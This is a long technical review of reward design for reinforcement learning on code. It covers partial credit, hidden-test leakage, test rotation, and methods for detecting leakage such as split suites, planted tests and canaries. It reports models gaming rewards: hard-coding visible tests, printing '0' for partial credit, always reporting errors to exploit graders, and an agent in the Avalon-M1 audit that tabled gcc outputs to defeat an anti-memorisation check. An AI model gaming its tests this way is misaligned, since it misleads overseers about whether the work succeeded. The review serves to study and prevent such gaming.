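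They also argue that squaring discourages programs that hack the early tests. The training suites mixed visible and hidden tests, so a program could earn prefix credit by hard-coding answers to the visible ones. If the first two tests in a suite of 16 were visible, hard-coding them would earn 0.125 under the prefix reward but only 0.016 under the squared one. The benchmark scores do not show whether this happened. Squaring also lowers the reward for half-finished programs that don't hard-code answers, which could explain the improvement even if no hacking occurred.

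Partial credit also reduces the harm from wrong tests. *X-Coder* trained its models on the fractional reward and took expected outputs from a majority vote among programs written by several models. In a check on existing problems, a vote among eight programs gave the right output 94.7% of the time. If errors were independent, only about a third of 20-test suites would be free of them, though the real share should be higher because errors probably cluster on hard problems. When one of the 20 tests is wrong, a correct program earns 0.95 under the fractional reward but 0 under pass/fail, which would reward only programs that reproduce the mistake.

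### Credit for running at all

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostics* that partial credit can also make training worse. They trained Qwen3 4B to solve contest problems in Lua, a programming language with relatively little public code. The main run used a pass/fail reward. Two other runs gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer.

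The share of this partial credit rose faster than the share of full passes. The models often labeled an answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0". On 105 held-out problems, the two models passed 13.33% and 15.62% of the time, compared with 24.76% for the model trained on pass/fail. On a larger benchmark, they scored 18.57% and 20.16%, compared with 23.00% for the pass/fail model. That difference could be chance, because an ordinary pass/fail run with the same settings scored only 19.87%.

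GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so a reward of 0.2 can give a program the same advantage as a reward of 1. Suppose eight of 16 programs crash and earn 0, and the other eight print "0" and earn 0.2. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so printing "0" gets an advantage of +1. A correct program gets the same advantage in a pass/fail group where half the programs pass. Reducing the reward for printing "0" to 0.01 would not change its advantage in this group.

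Correct programs raise the average reward and can reverse the effect. With a credit of 0.2, a program that prints "0" stays above average when crashes outnumber correct programs by more than four to one. Such a ratio is most likely early in training and on hard problems, where guidance matters most.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the visible tests, and the models learned to hard-code those tests. They kept the pass/fail reward, which worked even when success was very rare. In Fortran, only 0.09% of the untrained model's programs passed on the training problems. Over one epoch of training, 6.64% of its programs passed, and its benchmark score rose from about 0% to 15%. The training prompt included advice on common Fortran mistakes, which probably helped the model get its first passes. Training with a pass/fail reward can therefore work with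 very few successes at the start if some of the problems are easy enough.

Sijwali and Saha's staged reward gives 0.6 to a program that prints "0", so it has the same weakness. Their pilot cannot show whether this caused harm, because it tested 20 prompts per model, the best model passed at least one test on only one of them, and no matching run used a pass/fail reward.

### When half-right programs hold back the policy

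Partial credit can slow training even if it goes only to programs that really are better than most. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses among unrelated answers to one problem. Training changes each answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

rate = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

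A mediocre answer can therefore grow faster than the best one because the policy writes it more often. Suppose the policy writes the program that starts from 0 in 30% of its attempts, a correct program in 1%, and programs that earn nothing in the rest. Under the fractional reward, the average is 0.295, and the rates are:

- flawed program: 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.295) = 0.197
- correct program: 0.01 × (1 − 0.295) = 0.007

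The flawed program's logit grows about 28 times as fast. Under pass/fail, its rate is slightly negative, and only the correct program grows.

Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding a mediocre answer above the worst ones can keep the policy from learning the best answer for an arbitrarily long time, if the best answer starts out rare enough. The policy first puts almost all its probability on the mediocre answer. It then rarely tries anything else, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Giving the mediocre answer the lowest reward avoids the delay, even though that reward is less accurate.

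The example may exaggerate the problem, because the flawed program and the correct one share almost all their code. Making one more likely could make the other more likely too. According to the analysis, when answers are similar in this sense, a mediocre answer does not necessarily prevent training from reaching the best one.

They tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

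In some cases where one instruction was much easier than the other, however, the model learned both quickly under partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. A large difference in difficulty is therefore a warning sign, but it is not enough to decide which reward to use.

### Partial credit for proofs

The largest gain from partial credit comes from programs with formal proofs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny together with proofs that they meet a given specification. The checker divides this task into proof obligations, such as showing that the result is right or that the program never reads past the end of an array. A partial proof earns

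Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

where r_c is the share of obligations of type c that the program meets and w_c is the weight of that type. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 on top.

The comparison run gave 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, with all other training settings the same:

| Training | Writing program and proof, % verified | Adding a proof to a correct program, % verified |
|---|---|---|
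| None | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Partial credit | 93.5 | 76.7 |

All these figures are for held-out problems, but Ma and colleagues also used those problems to choose each run's best checkpoint, so the trained models' scores are probably somewhat too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 22.5 points on the harder task. Their explanation for the gap is that partial credit still ranks the attempts in a group when all of them fail. The untrained model could already verify about two thirds of the held-out problems, so partial credit was probably most useful on the remaining third.

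This reward also gives credit to some useless programs. A program that meets all its safety obligations (weight 0.5) but none of its correctness obligations (weight 1) scores 0.33. A complete proof scores up to 3, but in a group without one, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still inflate small differences. The model did not converge on trivial programs, possibly because it produced many complete proofs from the start, which left partial ones below the group average.

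The reward has several protections against gaming. The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts, so adding trivial ones does not raise the reward. A program that changes the specification scores below any honest attempt. These protections are harder to reproduce with ordinary tests, which check only particular inputs.

### Useless programs and revealed tests

Partial credit can do harm by rewarding useless programs and by revealing individual tests. The program that prints "0" is an example of only the first problem. It would score 0.2 on almost any suite, so its reward provides almost no information about these particular tests. The second problem arises when a policy improves its fractional reward by fitting one hidden test after another, and the resulting programs may look quite competent.

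The two problems need different remedies and different measurements. Removing the credit for programs that merely run stops the policy from earning reward by printing "0", but a fractional reward would still reveal how many tests each program passes. Useless programs lower the rate of full passes, which developers can easily see. Revealed tests can raise that rate on the training suite, so developers need fresh tests for the same problems to detect the leak.

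| Experiment | Did partial credit pay for useless programs? | Did it reveal hidden tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Possibly, under the prefix reward | Not measured |
| Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues | Yes | Not measured, and the 0.2 credit reveals little |
| Shang and colleagues | It sometimes favoured half-right answers | No hidden tests, as the prompt stated both instructions |
| Ma and colleagues, programs with proofs | To some extent, but training still improved | No hidden tests, as the prompt included the specification |

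Ma and colleagues trained one model on partial credit from hidden tests, asking it to fix reported faults in real software projects as well as write a proof. For the fix, it earned the share of failing tests it made pass, minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus a bonus for a complete repair. Success rose from 59.6% to 72.5% on held-out faults and from 52.7% to 82.4% on the training faults. The model therefore went from doing about seven points worse on the training faults than on the held-out ones to doing about ten points better. Knowledge of the hidden tests could explain part of that change, but so could memorised fixes or greater familiarity with the training projects. Separating these explanations would require fresh tests for the training faults.

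### Error messages and test names

The reward formula matters much less if the policy also receives the test output. Suppose a test named "all_negative" fails with the message "input −7 −3, expected −3, got 0". The message contains the complete test, and even the name alone would lead a competent programmer to the fault.

Contest judges typically return a short status instead, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". With six possible statuses, each one carries at most 2.6 bits, but it can still reveal something about the tests. For example, if a slow program exceeds the time limit, the suite probably contains a large input.

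Fu and colleagues put whole tests into some of their training prompts. To teach the model to repair its mistakes, they showed it a failed program with the test's input, the expected output and the program's actual output. They then scored the repaired program with the same test suite. About 2,700 of the 8,700 prompts for Qwen3-4B-2507 were repair prompts, so roughly a third revealed a test that counted towards the reward. The bit limits for rewards do not cover this information, because it reaches the model through the prompt.

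Such feedback is harmless if it contains nothing secret. In the proof experiments, the model had up to 20 turns and could use the checker to find which obligations had failed and where. The checker only compared the program with a specification the model already had. A developer with hidden tests could offer similar help by writing separate tests for feedback and never using them for reward.

### Rounding, noise and one-bit comparisons

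A developer could also keep the fractional reward but make it less precise, most simply by rounding it down. With steps of a quarter, a 20-test suite has five possible rewards instead of 21, which lowers the ceiling on what each reward can leak from 4.4 bits to 2.3. But many real improvements then don't raise the reward. A program that passes 14 tests gets the same 0.5 as one that passes 10.

Rounding also doesn't stop every method of extracting the tests. The boosting attack on leaderboards would still work, because a reward rounded down to quarters shows whether a guess got at least half the answers right. A learner can also find a program that passes exactly 14 tests and then change it slightly. If the reward rises to 0.75, the change made the program pass another test.

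Random noise hides small differences but doesn't remove them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a learner would need about 128 scores for each program to separate one that passes 19 tests from one that passes all 20 by two standard errors. In theory, this protects individual suites more than it slows general learning, because a skill that helps on all 10,000 problems can benefit from 1.6 million scores, while a quirk of one suite affects only 160.

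Noise does more damage under GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, even slight noise makes their rewards differ, and the division turns those differences into full-sized advantages. A developer would have to drop such groups before adding the noise, or leave out the division. A formal guarantee like Thresholdout's would require noise as large as the whole reward scale.

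With one-bit comparisons, the training algorithm would receive only one bit per program, indicating whether it scored above its group's median. A group of 16 programs would carry at most 16 bits, compared with up to 70 for fractional rewards. The policy could still learn from groups in which every program fails some tests. However, if the better half contained four correct programs and four flawed ones, all eight would get the same advantage. Comparing each program with the best so far, as the Ladder does, would work even worse, because no later program could beat one that had passed every test.

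Of these methods, the experiments above measured the loss in performance only for the most extreme form of rounding. A pass/fail reward is a fractional reward rounded down to 0 or 1, and Fu and colleagues found that it scored about four points lower than the prefix reward. None of the experiments tried intermediate steps or comparisons within a group. Noise has a little more support, because Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates some random errors in the scores, but they did not show that noise would keep hidden tests secret.

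## How often should problems return and tests be replaced?

Rounding or noise limits what one score reveals about a test. A developer can also limit how many scores each test contributes to, by changing the tests between visits to a problem. In the running example, the policy visits the problem once per epoch, and the developer has four main options:

- **Fixed suite:** the same 20 tests score every visit.
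- **Random subset:** the sandbox draws 20 tests from a fixed pool of 200 at each visit.
- **Scheduled replacement:** the developer swaps all 20 tests for new ones after a set number of visits, here two.
- **Fresh tests:** a generator writes 20 new tests for every visit.

| Schedule | Different tests used in ten epochs | Average scores per test | Tests at the tenth visit that scored earlier programs |
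|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 20 | 160 | 20 |
| Random subset | about 130 | about 25 | about 12 |
| Replacement every two visits | 100 | 32 | 20, from one visit |
| Fresh tests | 200 | 16 | 0 |

### What earlier scores still reveal

If a problem keeps the same tests each time it returns, all its earlier scores come from the tests that will score the next program. A wrong program that passes once will pass every time the problem returns.

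A random subset slows this down. Suppose only one of the 200 tests in the pool is a list of only negative numbers. The program that starts from a best sum of 0 then passes at about nine visits in ten. At those visits GRPO treats it like a correct program, and at the others it makes the program less likely. The flawed program therefore becomes less likely only slowly, and the test has a 35% chance of never being used in ten epochs. But the pool stays the same, so the scores continue to leak information about it, and a program with a flaw that none of the 200 tests catches earns the full reward throughout training.

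After a scheduled replacement, old scores are useless for fitting the particular tests in the new suite, as long as the new tests are independent of the old ones. Between replacements, the suite can leak as much as any fixed suite. A developer could instead replace five of the 20 tests at each visit, which changes the reward more smoothly. Each test would then be used for four visits, and 15 of the 20 tests at each visit would be carried over from the previous one.

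With fresh tests, the policy writes its 16 programs before the tests exist, so none of the programs can depend on earlier scores from those tests. This avoids the adaptive queries that weaken a reused holdout. A table of answers to the last epoch's inputs doesn't help on the new tests. A shortcut that is right on 90% of inputs may pass a fixed suite once by luck and then keep passing it, but it has only a 12% chance of passing fresh tests each time the problem returns.

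The sandbox should draw one set of tests per group and use it to score all 16 programs. The programs already exist when scoring starts, so drawing separate tests for each one would not keep the tests any more secret, and it would add noise to the rewards. For example, if a program passes 97% of the generator's tests, two identical copies of it, each scored on its own 20 tests, would get different pass/fail rewards about half the time. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other.

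Fresh tests stop a policy from memorising answers, but the policy can still learn which inputs the generator tends to produce. Fresh tests can also be less thorough than a good fixed suite. If the generator writes random lists of ten numbers, ten epochs of fresh tests have only an 18% chance of including an all-negative list. A fixed suite with one hand-picked negative list would always catch code that mishandles such lists.

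### Which new tests resist guessing?

New tests don't prevent leakage if their inputs are predictable. If the input is a single whole number from 1 to 10, then 20 new tests will mostly repeat old inputs, and a policy can pass them all with a table of ten answers.

Gallego drew six design rules from the experiments with graphics kernels. One is that developers should assume the model already knows any test value that comes from a short, public list. Keeping the value out of the task description does not help if it is a published standard, as it was in one of the kernel runs.

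The held-out configurations that still worked as tests differed in ways the models could not look up. They changed how the input data were distributed, ran the same code in a heavier setting or used arithmetic that the search had never run. Problem sizes are not limited to a fixed list, but programmers favour some, so Gallego recommends less common ones. The models had written specialised kernels for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, and the held-out sizes 192 and 1,536 exposed these kernels only because they are not powers of two.

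In the running example, following this advice means using a list of 73,418 numbers rather than 100,000, and drawing values from the whole 32-bit range. The generator should also vary the shape of the data, for example with lists that are almost all negative or contain one enormous value.

The other rules cover the checks around the tests:

- Check task descriptions for details of the held-out tests.
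- Do not rely on instructions that forbid gaming, because a program can obey their wording and still special-case the tests.
- Search the code for branches on test values, which is cheap but finds only explicit special cases.
- Measure everything the reward measures. Of nine kernels that Gallego classed as tuned to the measured configurations, eight gave correct answers on the held-out one and ran slower than the starting kernel. A check of correctness alone would have passed them.
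- Report the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures.

### An audit of 147 training environments

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a long training run in which copies of a 120-billion-parameter model worked in teams on 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own grader. Every one to three days, the researchers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for signs of cheating or faulty grading. By the end, they had merged 305 fixes.

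In one environment, the agents had to build a C compiler. They could see the test programs, and the sandbox contained a working compiler, gcc. To catch compilers that only stored answers, the grader ran altered copies of the test programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran gcc on all the visible programs and stored the outputs in a table. Its compiler ignored names and spacing when looking up a program, so it matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best compiler built without cheating scored 289.

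Zarov and colleagues then made deeper alterations, such as rewriting constants and adding statements that do nothing, which raised the table's miss rate from 0% to 98.6%. They say the complete fix is to generate new test programs for each build. The agent did not learn these answers from scores, since it could see the inputs and compute the outputs, but the episode still shows that lightly editing an old test does not make it a new one.

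The audit found another fault, called a constant-answer floor by Zarov and colleagues, that fresh tests would not fix. In a graphics task, the correct outcome for 93% of the visible compilation tests was an error. The top three submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from reporting an error every time. The best honest submission scored 0.37. If a generator keeps producing the same mix of outcomes, a constant answer scores as well on new tests as on old ones.

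The remedy is a score that gives no credit for guessing. For tests with valid and invalid inputs, one option is Youden's J:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

A program that always reports an error scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a coin flip also averages 0. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking in advance that empty, constant and always-failing programs score about zero in every environment.

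The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that feedback, metadata or error messages revealed some of the reference material, such as a correct answer or the names of hidden tests. One environment listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. The repaired versions report only correctness, scores and counts. Fresh tests would limit the damage from such a leak, because a revealed answer would be out of date by the time the problem returned.

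### How exams limit the use of questions

Computerised adaptive exams choose each question based on the examinee's earlier answers. The most informative questions therefore tend to come up often, as Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007) note in their review of ways to control this. Examinees can pass these questions on to others. According to *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates*, examinees who know some of the questions beforehand get scores that are markedly too high.

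*Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the testing organisation ETS, explains that the makers of these exams could not write new questions each time because large question pools are expensive and examinees may take the exam at any time of year. The report discusses a method by Sympson and Hetter that keeps popular questions below a maximum rate of use. After the computer chooses a question, it shows it only with a certain probability. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, by van der Linden and Choi, describes a later method that makes questions unavailable at random and automatically adjusts the probabilities to keep exposure under a preset limit. Exam makers can also divide the pool into smaller banks and rotate them, which improves control over exposure with little loss of accuracy.

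Limiting how often each question is used protects an exam because each examinee sees only a few of the questions. A policy is more like a single examinee who returns every epoch and retains what they learned. Drawing 20 tests from a pool of 200 limits each test's rate of use to 10%, but its total uses still grow over the epochs. Developers therefore need to limit the total uses of each test and retire it when it reaches that limit.

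Exam makers also estimate the difficulty of each question in advance, so they can compare examinees who answered different questions. Few test suites for code come with such estimates, so changing the tests can shift the reward by an unknown amount.

### Which problems should return

Some training methods also choose which problems come back, which affects how many scores each test suite produces. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) brings back problems that the policy solves about half the time. With pass/fail rewards, the learning signal from a problem with pass rate p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

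Their method stores problems with a pass rate between 25% and 75% and takes up to three quarters of each batch from this store, starting with those closest to 50%. A problem must wait ten steps before it returns, and it leaves the store after 15 returns. On mathematics problems, the models improved faster at first than with ordinary training, partly because they wasted fewer attempts on problems they could not solve. They then levelled off and ended no better. In two of the three comparisons, ordinary training ran for longer and levelled off about two points higher.

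Baroian and Berger suggest that their settings reused a small number of problems too aggressively, but they had no repeated runs to confirm this. They also tried waiting two to 20 steps before reusing problems and found little difference. They consider that test invalid because the model, Qwen2.5-Math, did about as well when it trained on the same 32 problems at every step, and earlier work had shown that such models can improve even with random rewards.

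The pass rate that gives the strongest learning signal also gives the highest ceiling on leakage, one bit per score. With 16 attempts per visit, a stored problem can produce 256 scores over its first visit and 15 returns. If its pass rate stays between 25% and 75%, the ceiling is about 208 to 256 bits, compared with 160 bits in the running example, and the returns can come much closer together. A developer using this method with hidden tests would have to replace the tests based on the number of scores, because the number of epochs would no longer measure exposure.

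Qin and colleagues do the opposite with ReMind, which brings back problems the policy has already mastered. Each newly mastered problem has a 25% chance of joining a queue. Every fifth step, problems from the queue fill 10% of the batch. A problem leaves the queue if the policy still solves it at every attempt, and otherwise goes to the back for another review.

These reviews made up only about 2% of the training problems, yet the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks rose from 60.25 with plain GRPO to 64.06 with ReMind. Three more ReMind runs averaged 64.18, so the result does not depend on one lucky run, although the GRPO figure appears to come from a single run. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems raised the average to 62.92, so much of the gain came from review of any kind. Scores were lower when reviews made up 4% or 10% of the problems than when they made up 2%. A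 second epoch of plain GRPO also did worse than one epoch with ReMind.

ReMind should leak much less than Prompt Replay because it adds few scores, and most of those are predictable passes that carry little information. However, it counts a problem as mastered even when the pass was a false positive. Reviewing the problem with the same tests would confirm the mistake, while fresh tests might expose it. If the policy fails the fresh tests, it may have forgotten the solution or never had a correct one. Neither study used code tests, so neither tried reviewing problems with fresh ones.

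### What new tests cost

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how little work it can take to generate tests. A language model writes small programs that produce inputs for a problem. Some produce random inputs within the allowed ranges, or inputs for each possible type of answer, such as YES and NO. Others produce inputs meant to break likely wrong solutions. Up to eight human-written solutions then compute the expected outputs, which count as reliable if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

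The method cost an average of $0.23 per problem. He and colleagues used it to make fixed suites for 26,600 problems, but a developer could rerun the same input programs each time a problem returned and pay only for computing time. The method needs existing solutions, which only 68% of the collected problems had.

He and colleagues compared their tests with those of TACO, an older collection, on programs by a 7-billion-parameter model. They used official verdicts to decide which programs were correct:

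| Tests | Passing programs that were correct | Correct programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 21.0% |
| HARDTESTGEN without the inputs meant to break solutions | 64.7% | 8.0% |
| HARDTESTGEN, all inputs | 79.2% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from the inputs meant to break solutions. In the running example, a program that generates such inputs would produce lists of only negative numbers, so every suite would include that edge case with different values.

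Better tests also seemed to improve training. He and colleagues trained one model on about 5,000 problems with each set of tests. On 105 other problems, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with their tests and to 57.1% with TACO's. Single-attempt success rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with their tests and fell to 37.0% with TACO's. With one run for each set, the difference in single-attempt success could easily be chance.

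The main risk of generating tests without supervision is that correct programs will fail them, as 8.3% did. If each generated test has a 0.5% chance of a wrong expected output, about 9.5% of 20-test suites contain at least one wrong test, and no correct program can pass those suites. With fixed suites, correct programs fail the affected problems for the whole run. Generating fresh tests at each visit instead exposes every problem to a faulty suite about one visit in ten, but the error does not carry over to the next visit unless it comes from the solutions used to compute the expected outputs.

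Writing good tests takes people a lot of work. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects attempts by Codeforces contestants to break each other's programs with new inputs after those programs had passed the site's initial tests. Contestants gain points for a success and lose points for a failure. Only about 40% of roughly a million attempts succeeded, and 15.4% used inputs that broke the rules of the problem. After dropping successful attempts whose inputs were too long for the site to report in full, Hort and Moonen had 288,617 usable tests for 5,578 problems.

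Models can do some of this work. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automated agent that looks for inputs on which a given program fails. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that the models of that time were substantially worse than human experts at writing test cases, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

New tests also make rewards harder to compare between epochs. If the average reward falls from 60% to 50% after a replacement, the policy may have got worse or the new tests may be harder. This does not affect GRPO, because it compares only programs run on the same tests. But Prompt Replay and ReMind both select problems using pass rates from earlier visits, so a harder suite could change their selections.

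### An illustrative budget

The transcript bound for reused holdouts gives a rough way to limit the number of scores per suite. The following budget is an illustration, not a recommendation, and assumes a generator draws every test independently.

The running example has ten visits of 16 programs with pass/fail rewards. Suppose the developer retires each suite after v visits. The programs at the last of those visits can depend on the 16(v − 1) earlier scores from that suite, so there are about 16 × 2^(16(v − 1)) programs to cover. With n tests per suite, S suites in the whole run and a total error chance of 5%, the radius is

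r = sqrt( ( ln(16 × 2^(16(v − 1))) + ln(S / 0.05) ) / (2n) )

This limits how far any submitted program's pass rate on its suite can exceed its true pass rate.

| Limit on scores per suite | Suites in ten epochs | Radius with 20 tests per suite | Tests per suite for a radius of 0.2 | Total tests for a radius of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 0.45 | 101 | 1,010 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.68 | 231 | 1,155 |
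| 80 | 2 | 1.13 | 636 | 1,272 |
| 160 | 1 | 1.62 | 1,320 | 1,320 |

(The earlier figure of 1.69 for a fixed suite also covers programs written after the last score.)

With 20 tests, only a limit of 16 or 32 scores gives any guarantee. The limit of 16 also needs the fewest tests in total for a radius of 0.2, though only about a quarter fewer than a fixed suite. Its bigger advantage is speed, because each program runs on 101 tests instead of 1,320.

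The case for replacement is weaker if the developer has a fixed stock of tests. With 200 tests, ten single-use suites of 20 give a radius of 0.45, while one suite of 200 that scores every visit gives 0.51. The larger suite is much stricter, since a program that fails 1% of tests has an 82% chance of passing all 20 tests in a small suite but only a 13% chance of passing all 200. If the sandbox can run all 200 tests on each visit, the larger suite may be the better choice.

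These limits assume the worst possible learner, and GRPO is far from that. In the training experiments, 25 repeats of a maths problem did little harm to general skill, so a limit of one visit per suite may be stricter than necessary. Reaching a radius of 0.2 for 10,000 problems would also take about ten million tests, which only a generator could supply. People would then accomplish more by writing input programs for edge cases than by writing individual tests, because each program can supply new tests at every visit.

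## How can leakage be measured in a training run?

Using the fresh-test gap to measure leakage in a run requires a second suite made in the same way as the first. A developer who writes the second suite later can easily make it harder by accident, as happened with the new ImageNet photographs. The developer can avoid this by splitting the existing tests into two suites.

### Splitting each suite in two

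Before training, the developer randomly splits each problem's tests into two halves. The reward half scores the policy's programs as usual. The developer also runs the monitoring half on the same programs but only logs the results. The fresh-test gap is the difference between the share of programs that pass every test in the reward half and the share that pass every test in the monitoring half.

Because the split is random, the expected gap before training is zero, even if single problems show large ones.

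Suppose the running example has 40 tests, one of which uses a list of only negative numbers. Before training, 40% of the policy's programs start with a best sum of 0 and so fail that test but no others. If the shuffle puts the negative list in the monitoring half, these programs pass only the reward half, and the gap is +40 points. If the shuffle puts it in the reward half, the gap is −40 points. Both are equally likely, so the average gap is zero.

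If the negative list is in the monitoring half, GRPO reinforces the flawed programs during training, and their share might rise to 60%. If the list is in the reward half, training removes those programs and the gap shrinks to zero. Over many problems like this one, the average gap would be +30 points, even though no program contains a memorised answer.

Splitting an existing suite of 20 tests would leave only ten for the reward, which makes it easier for a shortcut to pass. Generating 40 tests and putting 20 in each half avoids this. Near-identical tests should go in the same half. Otherwise a policy that fits one will also pass the similar test in the other half, which hides the leak.

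### A worked example

Suppose a run has 1,000 problems, and the policy writes 16 programs for each one per epoch. The developer calculates a gap for each problem and averages them. If the problems' gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√1,000, or about 0.63 points, and the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.2 points. These invented results show how a leak might look:

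| Epoch | Pass the reward half | Pass the monitoring half | Gap, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 31.5% | −0.3 | −1.5 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 58.0% | 57.1% | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| 5 | 74.6% | 71.8% | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| 10 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 5.2 | 4.0 to 6.4 |

After two epochs, the gap could be due to chance, but by the fifth it is clearly above zero. Even so, most of the improvement is real, since the pass rate on the monitoring half rose by 46.4 points.

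The calculation has to treat each problem as one observation, because its 16 programs share the same split and often the same flaw. Counting all 16,000 programs as independent could make the interval up to four times too narrow. Small leaks also take many problems to detect, and an interval of plus or minus half a point would need about 6,100.

With only a few dozen problems, a split that leaves one half harder than the other can dominate the result. To correct for this, the developer can train a second copy of the model with the halves swapped and average the two gaps. If both copies reach about the same skill level, the differences in difficulty roughly cancel out.

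### Why validation problems are not enough

Developers more often compare success on training problems with success on validation problems. Suppose that in the worked example the validation problems were equally hard at the start, had suites of 20 tests and ended with a pass rate of 64.0%. The gap between training and validation is then 19.1 points, which the monitoring half divides into two parts:

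- **83.1 − 77.9 = 5.2 points** come from fitting the reward half's tests.
- **77.9 − 64.0 = 13.9 points** carry over to tests that never produced a reward.

The 13.9 points mostly reflect skill at these particular problems, such as a memorised algorithm. They can also include gains from learning the test author's habits, which both halves of a problem's tests share. New tests from the same source would remove at most the 5.2 points. To reduce the rest, the developer would need more problems or fewer epochs.

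Without the monitoring half, the developer would see only the 19.1-point gap, and a gap like that can appear without a test leak, as in the 20-epoch MATH run.

### Planted tests

The split measures the size of a leak but does not show whether the policy learned what a test contains or just kept a flawed program that passed. A planted test can show this because its expected output cannot be worked out from the problem statement.

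In the running example, the task is to find the largest sum of a non-empty stretch, so the statement does not define an answer for an empty list. The developer adds an empty list to the reward tests and draws its expected output at random from four options: 0, −1, NONE and EMPTY. Programming skill cannot reveal which option was drawn, so if the policy's programs come to print it more often than chance allows, the information must have come from the reward.

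The developer repeats this on many problems, with a separate draw for each. The draw does not depend on which option the policy tends to print, such as 0 for an empty list. Before training, the expected share of matches among programs that print one of the four options is therefore exactly 25%. With 200 planted tests, the share would usually fall between 19% and 31% by chance, even if the policy always gave the same answer to a given problem. A share of 40% after ten epochs would be strong evidence of a leak.

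The set of options has to be small, because a policy that never guesses the answer gets no reward for it, as in the experiment with the label 929725. Planted tests also interfere with training, because under a pass/fail reward, an otherwise correct program earns 0 if it prints the wrong option. The developer should therefore plant them in only a small share of the problems.

*EvilGenie* contains an accidental example. One of its problems asks for a pair of numbers (A, M) that satisfies a condition for a given N. When N is 1, any positive A works with M = 1, but the checker accepts only (20250126, 1). A policy that learned to print this pair might have got it from the reward or from a copy of the public contest in its training text. Using freshly drawn answers rules out the training text as the source.

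### Canaries

Planted tests resemble canaries, which researchers use to measure how much a language model memorises. As *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, explains, they insert a made-up sample into the training data and later check how predictable it is to the model, compared with all the samples they could have inserted instead. The usual measure, called exposure, is

exposure = log2(number of possible canaries) − log2(rank of the inserted one)

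If the inserted canary ranks first of 1,024 candidates, its exposure is 10 bits. A planted test with four options can reach at most 2 bits. The survey notes that a deliberately mislabelled example has a similar effect to a canary in supervised learning. A planted test is more like the mislabelled example than the canary, because the policy never sees the test's answer as text.

A brief search found no published reinforcement learning run with planted tests in a hidden suite. The experiments with a wrong mathematics label and a hidden word come close, but each run had only one secret to learn. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) studies the related question of whether a developer used private documents in reinforcement learning. A random string of ten tokens in the documents barely distinguished models trained on those documents from other models, with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Canaries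 that affected the model through the reward worked better. This suggests that a developer should check planted tests by running the policy's programs, rather than by measuring the probability the model assigns to the answer.

Planted tests, or canaries, can also understate leakage. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that in supervised fine-tuning, the result depends on where the canaries appear, how far apart they are and what context the model gets in the check, even when the number of repetitions is the same. A developer should therefore use the training prompts for the check. A low reading for canaries does not show that the ordinary tests haven't leaked.

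*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) points out that a model trained on human feedback could memorise data during fine-tuning, reward model training or reinforcement learning. If the developer draws the planted answers only after the starting model is final, the model cannot have memorised them at an earlier stage.

### Detecting which problems a model trained on

An outsider who has only the finished model cannot split its tests or plant new ones. For such cases, researchers have built detectors that estimate whether a given problem was in the training data, a task called membership inference. Most detectors look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, but reinforcement learning produces little of this signal. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) put 64 benchmark problems among 640 GRPO prompts and found a far weaker signal than after supervised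 training. It attributes the difference to the reward being computed without the text of the reference solution.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem, RL-MIA. They added half the problems from each of several mathematics and logic sets to a reinforcement learning run, and a detector had to identify that half. Their own detector, Self-Critique, works in three steps:

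1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most probable next token, and the detector records the model's uncertainty (entropy) at each token.
2. The model sees its own answer and has to solve the problem in a different way.
3. The detector compares the two records of uncertainty. The more alike they are, the more likely it is that the model trained on the problem.

Detection relies on the idea that rewards narrow the policy's approach to a problem until the policy has difficulty producing another. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unusual approach without showing the model its first answer, detection fell to about chance.

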